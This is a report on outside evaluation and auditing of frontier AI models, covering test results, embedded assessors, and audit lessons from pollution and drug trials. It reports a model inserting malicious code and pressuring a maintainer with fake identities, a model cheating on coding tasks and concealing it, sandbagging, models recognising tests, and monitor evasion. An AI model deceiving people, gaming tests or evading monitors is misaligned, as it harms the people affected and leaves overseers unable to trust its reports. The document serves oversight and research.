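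In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused, to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself, so AISI's security team noticed the activity through general monitoring, after unusual data had left the test systems.

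The 19 actions occurred in only 10 runs, and AISI says that most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

These percentages are not reliable as rates for each model. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the usual formulas for confidence intervals do not apply. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not explain every case. But AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.

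Evaluators need to switch safeguards off to test whether a model lacks the ability to carry out an attack, because otherwise they cannot tell inability from refusal. But a violation without safeguards is weak evidence against a safety claim about the product that customers use. AISI ran the exercise without the developers' hacking filters, so it cannot tell whether the filters would have stopped Mythos 5. It says that the tested configurations are not on sale and that there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

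If a model does nothing harmful without its filters, it will probably do no worse with them. A violation without filters still matters wherever people use the model that way, including in developers' own research and trusted partners' work. For those users, AISI's result is direct evidence that such behaviour is possible, but not of how often it happens.

Rankings can also depend on whether evaluators switch off a model's safeguards. CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3, a fair way to compare ability. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The ranking does not measure how much help a criminal would get, and a weaker model that cooperates might give more than a stronger one that refuses.

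### Three scores for one model

Evaluators can agree on every action a model took and still report very different results. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

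GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the attempts that involved cheating.

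| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Each way of handling the cheating attempts has a problem. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding loopholes that might not exist in real work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is nearly six years of full-time work.

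METR rightly considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. A less careful evaluator could have followed its usual rule and reported only 11.3 hours, which would have made Sol look about as capable as the older Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier revision for GPT-5.4, from about 13 hours to 6, was small compared with the spread in Sol's figures.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its outside judgement relied partly on evidence from the developer.

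For a safety claim, the cheating may matter more than the time horizon. A company that wants to give Sol unsupervised work needs to know how often it breaks the rules, and none of the three figures includes that rate. The rate would also depend on the test set-up, since METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### When two developers tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its external filters for the other, and they exchanged results before publishing them in August.

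*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise, which tested four OpenAI models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A Claude-based agent played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored them. Overall, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

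Anthropic had little commercial reason to praise a competitor's model, so its favourable finding about o3 is fairly credible. The unfavourable findings are harder to interpret, partly because Anthropic had built the test software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the software handled tools in a way unfamiliar to them. Bowman and colleagues don't think these errors substantially affected the results on misuse or sycophancy, but the errors complicated the tests that relied heavily on tools.

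In another test, models had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often, but most of the gap came from differences in general performance under Anthropic's set-up, which did not keep the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. A model that cannot complete the main task will rarely complete the side task unnoticed as well, so the gap alone does not show that the Claude models are more dangerous.

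Some of OpenAI's tests had the opposite bias. In one set, OpenAI took conversations in which human testers had found weaknesses in particular OpenAI models and replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude did better than o3, as one would expect when the attacks had been designed for OpenAI's models. New attacks aimed at Claude might have exposed weaknesses that the replayed ones missed.

Grading errors also affected the comparison. OpenAI tested the models on 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 variations, and an automated grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Staff read a large selection of the responses marked as failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which often counted a tactful refusal as a failure. It made this mistake with every model, but more often with Claude. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly weaker after allowing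 for these mistakes.

OpenAI usually left Claude's step-by-step reasoning on during testing, while Anthropic turned it off for its main set of simulated conversations. This difference could affect the results, because OpenAI found that Claude resisted one kind of attack better without reasoning. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

### Independence or a different test?

Outside evaluators usually run a different test from the developer's, so a worse result doesn't necessarily mean that the developer went easy on itself. For example, if the maker of the support agent finds no wrongful refunds in 1,000 attempts and an outside evaluator finds 40, the difference may come from the tests.

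Two more tests would help to separate these explanations. The outsider could run the maker's test, and the maker could run the outsider's. If the outsider gets 40 wrongful refunds with the maker's own messages, version and settings, something went wrong in how the maker ran, scored or reported its test. If the maker also gets about 40 with the outsider's messages, the test explains the difference, and the maker's mistake was to choose an easy one. (That choice may still reflect its interests.)

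The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did not include this swap, because each company ran its own tests on both companies' models. Whenever the tester changed, the test changed too. The 180 pairs of developer and outside results in *Evaluation Cards* cannot answer the question either, because they record so few settings.

There is better evidence that a test's method alone can change its result. Bowman and colleagues used a second auditing agent, which chose its own lines of attack and held many short conversations instead of fewer long ones. It investigated each model 50 times. On misuse, o3 generally did as well as the Claude models or better in the first agent's tests, but had no advantage over them in the second agent's. The same company tested the same models for similar behaviour, so the evaluator's independence cannot explain the difference.

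A stronger test can have a much larger effect on the results. In an October 2025 re-test of published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them. A developer could have run equally strong attacks, but an independent evaluator is more likely to want to run them and to publish the results.

Outside results often agree with developers' claims, at least in direction. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, and some sceptics accused the company of exaggerating. AISI's tests partly support Anthropic. The first Mythos checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps of the range, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But GPT-5.5 soon finished the range as often as that checkpoint had,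 which supports the sceptics' point that Mythos was less exceptional than it first seemed. The usual worry that developers will understate risks is partly reversed here, because Anthropic was claiming that its model was dangerous, although a reputation for powerful models can also be good for business.

Two outside evaluators can also check each other's results. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on general software tasks. The agreement is stronger evidence because the two organisations used different tasks. When AISI left out any one model, its own estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend.

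The agreement doesn't extend to the newest models, for which AISI's tasks had become nearly too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps this limit low to compare models over time, and accepts that it understates what they can do. Once a model passes every task, repeating the same tasks or using a more independent evaluator can't show how much more it can do.

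### Models that recognise a test

Comparing developers' tests with outside evaluators' tests helps only if their errors differ. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can distort both in the same way.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and always behaves well in them, but breaks a rule in 1% of the conversations it believes are real. Testers will measure a violation rate of 0.2%, while customers will experience a rate of 1%. With 10,000 test conversations, the 95% interval would run from about 0.12% to 0.31%, well below the rate customers experience. If an independent evaluator then runs another 10,000 conversations of the same kind, it will probably get about 0.2% as well. Because the two large studies agree, readers would have more confidence in a figure that is five times too low.

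METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and had considerable awareness of its situation. Apollo tested the same model for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to Forkast, a news site, the model tried to work out what one of the tests was for and adjust its behaviour. But in about 70% of the samples where it did this, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategies did not work. A model that recognises a test may therefore distort the result without making itself look better.

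Awareness can also make behaviour look worse. An agent that believes everyone in a scenario is fictional may do things it would not do to real people. AISI cannot yet tell how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation when it tried to deceive the software maintainer, who was a real person. If it did believe this, the run may exaggerate how the model would treat people it knew to be real, but the belief would not have protected the maintainer.

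Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use, as OpenAI tries to do with tests modelled on difficult conversations from its products. They can also check a model's chain of thought for mentions of being tested, and compare the model's behaviour with and without them. This second method works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training models on whether their reasoning looks acceptable, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

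Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected incidents during internal use and told METR about them. METR finds this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as a model systematically seeking power. The argument is reasonable for models that misbehave as clumsily as Sol, but weaker for models that are better at hiding their misbehaviour. METR makes much the same point, saying that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

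A falling violation rate could mean that a model is safer or that it has become better at hiding violations, and an evaluator who sees only the model's answers may not be able to tell which. METR considers this impossible to settle with ordinary testing before release, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

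## Outside assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a few embedded assessors this kind of deep access. Embedded assessors work in a developer's offices or on its internal systems for a period while another organisation employs them. The two companies offered quite different terms, and those terms affect how much anyone else can learn from the assessors' reports.

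### What an audit adds to a test

Suppose the maker of the support agent truthfully reports 1,000 attempts without a failure. An outside evaluator can send the agent another 1,000 messages, but can't learn from any number of messages that a manager overruled an engineer who wanted to delay the launch. An auditor could look for a record of the decision and interview the engineer.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's inner workings, its training process, governance records, staff, and information on how the company allocates its computing power. How much access they get would depend on the scope of the audit and how certain its conclusions need to be. They warn against "abstraction errors", such as judging a whole company from a test of one component. A model could do well on every safety test and still cause harm if thieves copied it, or if the company used it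 carelessly in its own research before releasing it.

A developer's safety claims can be about its model, such as "Our model refuses 99% of harmful requests," or about the company itself, such as "We investigate every case in which a model evades our monitoring." To check the second kind, outsiders need access to the company's records and staff.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors with good access still depend on the company for most of their documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much an audit's conclusions rely on the company's word.

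| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems | The peak of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all developers of the most capable AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
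| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, most conclusions hold only if the company has told the truth. An auditor of the support agent could read the test log the maker handed over, but would have to trust that it was complete. At AAL-4, the auditor could establish that the maker had no second log. This would be extremely hard at a company that runs huge numbers of experiments, and Brundage and colleagues say the necessary technology and organisations are lacking. They recommend funding research on AAL-3 and AAL-4 and trying early versions at the leading companies.

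### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR used to say that it was not an auditor, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. Its recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to audits, because METR examines the company's arguments and some of the unpublished evidence for them.

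The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions of their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe, and it gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its draft report. METR (2026) next reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published two versions of this review, one about the report as it stood in February and one about a revision it expected Anthropic to adopt. An appendix sets out the differences, so readers can see which objections the revision addressed.

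METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), shows most clearly what an outsider can find in a company's records. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which the review examines in detail.

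The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked just as reassuring as if they had all put it at zero. The form also stated that Anthropic would use the answers to help rule a danger threshold in or out, and referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage employees to underestimate the model.

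Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Because the company followed up only on the worrying answers, the process could easily lower its estimate of the risk but was unlikely to raise it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

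METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 out of 16. METR expected Anthropic to correct this small error, which no test of the model could have exposed.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. That was a fair way to judge a model already on sale. But a company deciding whether to release a new model has no record of public use to consult, so weak internal evidence matters much more then.

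METR's review also took about two months, from 6 March to publication on 8 May. Its conclusions covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, so by publication the review no longer covered the company's most capable model.

Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but let METR publish it without redactions. The company also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way. This made a veto less attractive, because outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

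One of METR's objections became more important later in the year. Even if AI could not fully automate research, METR argued, it might speed research up dramatically while people stayed in charge. METR returned to this subject on 5 November, in a review of Anthropic's August risk report. (It had reviewed the report's section on misalignment two weeks earlier.)

For the November review, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI would speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached that threshold. METR estimated that the company was improving its models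 about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's range is too wide to settle whether it had. Still, outsiders with access to internal data had cast serious doubt on a claim that nobody could have checked by testing Anthropic's public models.

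Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, and that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

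Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument, but it means that the most important evidence may often be hidden from readers. METR could explain its objections almost completely in May, when it was reviewing weak evidence. It had much better evidence in November but could publish much less of it.

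### Employee-level access at Anthropic

METR had tried shorter visits before either company set up a longer programme. One of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. In July and August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent a researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. The two researchers worked under escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

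METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. They expected more openness in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information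 or details of Anthropic's model architecture.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share other information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted text. Judging by these terms, the arrangement is closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1.

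The ban on seeing model architecture could matter if a risk depends on a model's design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, as METR does. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the reason is strong enough. The embedded team also keeps its work from other METR staff, even those working with Anthropic on different projects. This protects secrets but leaves fewer people at METR who can catch the team's mistakes.

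METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could publicly challenge. A customer who hears that "outside evaluators" reviewed Anthropic's work would therefore need to know their tier to judge how much they saw and how freely they could publish.

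Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is useful because banks, like AI companies, know more about their own risks than outsiders do. But bank examiners work for a regulator, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

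The table compares these four arrangements with METR's at Anthropic. Much of the detail about OpenAI comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

| Assessor | Access | Payment | Approval of people | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
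| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of the company's risk teams | None | Employees may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Unclear | OpenAI approves in advance the employees who may talk freely | Confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
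| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None | Unclear | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls the report, but may not include results on internal-only models |
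| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, mainly during training | Unclear | Unclear | Confidential information | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR plans to look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed in a reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that its policy of taking no payment covers its risk assessments.

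Apollo is assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are connected. For example, the lack of known attempts would be much less reassuring if OpenAI could not detect the reasoning.

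Apollo's agreement restricts how it can use information from OpenAI employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. Such remarks should be checked because the engineer may be wrong, but this rule lets OpenAI block publication of facts that only its employees can supply. As a partial safeguard, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

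Under a different restriction, Transluce can publish findings only about released models. It will review OpenAI's alignment tests, including how well they detect deception, and will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If the tests miss deception by that model, Transluce cannot publish the result, even though an unreleased model may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see them.

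Other terms in Transluce's agreement make gaps easier to spot. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and if OpenAI refuses, Transluce will publish what it asked for and how the refusal affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. These terms give OpenAI a reason to avoid unreasonable refusals, but they don't force it to share anything.

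Goodfire's role is less like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well help OpenAI make safer models, but its work does not give customers a fourth independent check on the company's claims.

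None of these five arrangements seems to have produced a public report by late November 2026. Transluce planned to start only in early December, and METR's list of publications included nothing from its embedded team at Anthropic. McCandlish described METR's November review as separate from the embedded programme, so it does not count as such a report. For now, a developer can cite these arrangements as evidence of openness but not of its models' safety.

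### The dispute over OpenAI's programme

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say OpenAI has not delivered it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

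The list of approved employees may be the most serious of these limits. If someone who is not on the list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so that person cannot quietly report a problem through Apollo. Von Arx points out that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and assessors are unlikely to ask for permission to discuss a problem they don't know about.

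OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

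A narrow scope is defensible in a first pilot. Assessors who spend months on a single training run may find problems that a broader review would miss. But if they found none, they would learn little about other training runs or how the company makes decisions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

The dispute had become more bitter in October, when OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a company spokesperson says the three violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two groups that investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents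 on the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI disputes the two men's account and says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something useful. The public evidence does not show whether the dismissals were fair.

The dismissals could affect the assessments in either case. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He is not a neutral witness, but if he is right, even employees on the approved list may be less candid. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that, the day before Anthropic announced its programme, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. METR also asked for timely publication and openness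 about redactions and limits on access.

### Standards and laws

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum conditions, and it is the closest thing to a shared standard for this work. It does not set a pass mark for models, and an evaluator could meet every condition and still design a poor test.

AEF-1 is useful mainly because it gives readers a common list for comparing assessments. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Transluce's six weeks there should exceed the 20 business days mentioned in the standard, whereas METR had only half that time with Claude Opus 5.5. But a longer visit does not make up for being unable to publish some of the results.

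Few laws require audits. The main American exception is SB 315, the Illinois law that requires yearly audits from 2028. California's voluntary designation could help a buyer judge an evaluator's qualifications, but not how much the evaluator was allowed to see.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. This commitment mainly covers testing models, so it is narrower than the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

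In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which is also voluntary. NPR reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. OpenAI says that its embedded programme supports this commitment, and Anthropic could say the same of the much broader access it gives METR. CNBC notes that the recent pledges do not specify how much access assessors will get, whom they will report to or who will fund them.

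## Evidence from other industries on who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded assessors, who have published too little to show whether being chosen by the developer affects their findings. Older industries offer better evidence. Economists have run an experiment on auditors who check factories for pollution, and medical researchers have compared thousands of drug trials by funder. A New York hiring law and Volkswagen's diesel cars show how official checks can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to who pays.

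### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

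Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They picked about half the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
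3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with separate measurements under both systems.

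| Share of readings within the legal limit (approximate) | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Auditors' readings for soot and dust under the old system also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without attracting attention.

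Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new system. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the fall sound more evenly split between the two than it was. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also increased the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings,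 the reduction shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. This makes sense given how the regulator punished plants. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up, much stronger than the reason they gave other plants.

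### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. In particular, it does not show that paying auditors from a central pool makes them honest by itself. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors work no matter who paid them.

There is weaker evidence on two parts of the new system, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at plants in the system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. That suggests the bonus helped, although no group of plants received everything except the bonus. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants outside the system, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too. Higher pay alone probably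 would not have helped, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and report as before.

In 2015, Gujarat extended the reforms across the state. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence who audits whom. Plants again pay for their own audits, but the price is fixed and they can no longer choose a cheaper or more lenient auditor.

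AI evaluators often describe their independence in terms of who pays them. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes one source of pressure, but Anthropic still chose METR and could choose another evaluator next time. The Gujarat results are a reason to worry about developers choosing their own evaluators, even when no fee is involved.

Back-checks could also work for AI. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests, using the same model version and settings. An accuracy bonus would be harder to copy because AI evaluation lacks the standard units and instruments used to measure pollution. Evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could get three very different time horizons depending on how they treated cheating. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with each other, they might all settle on the same easy test. A bonus might also reward luck when samples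 are small. If two honest evaluators each gave a model ten attempts, one could easily record three successes and the other six.

The Gujarat auditors' main fault was making up readings, and there is no sign that METR or SecureBio does anything similar. AI evaluators are more likely to ask too narrow a question or run out of time, and a back-check that repeats the same narrow test will not reveal either problem. Few evaluators also report to anyone who can punish a developer as severely as Gujarat's regulator can punish a plant, so better reports may do less to change developers' behaviour.

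### Drug companies and their trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that doctors rely on. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) examined whether this affects the results by reviewing 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

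The reviewers expressed the differences as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1 means an outcome is equally common in both groups, and a ratio of 1.27 means it is 27% more common among sponsored studies.

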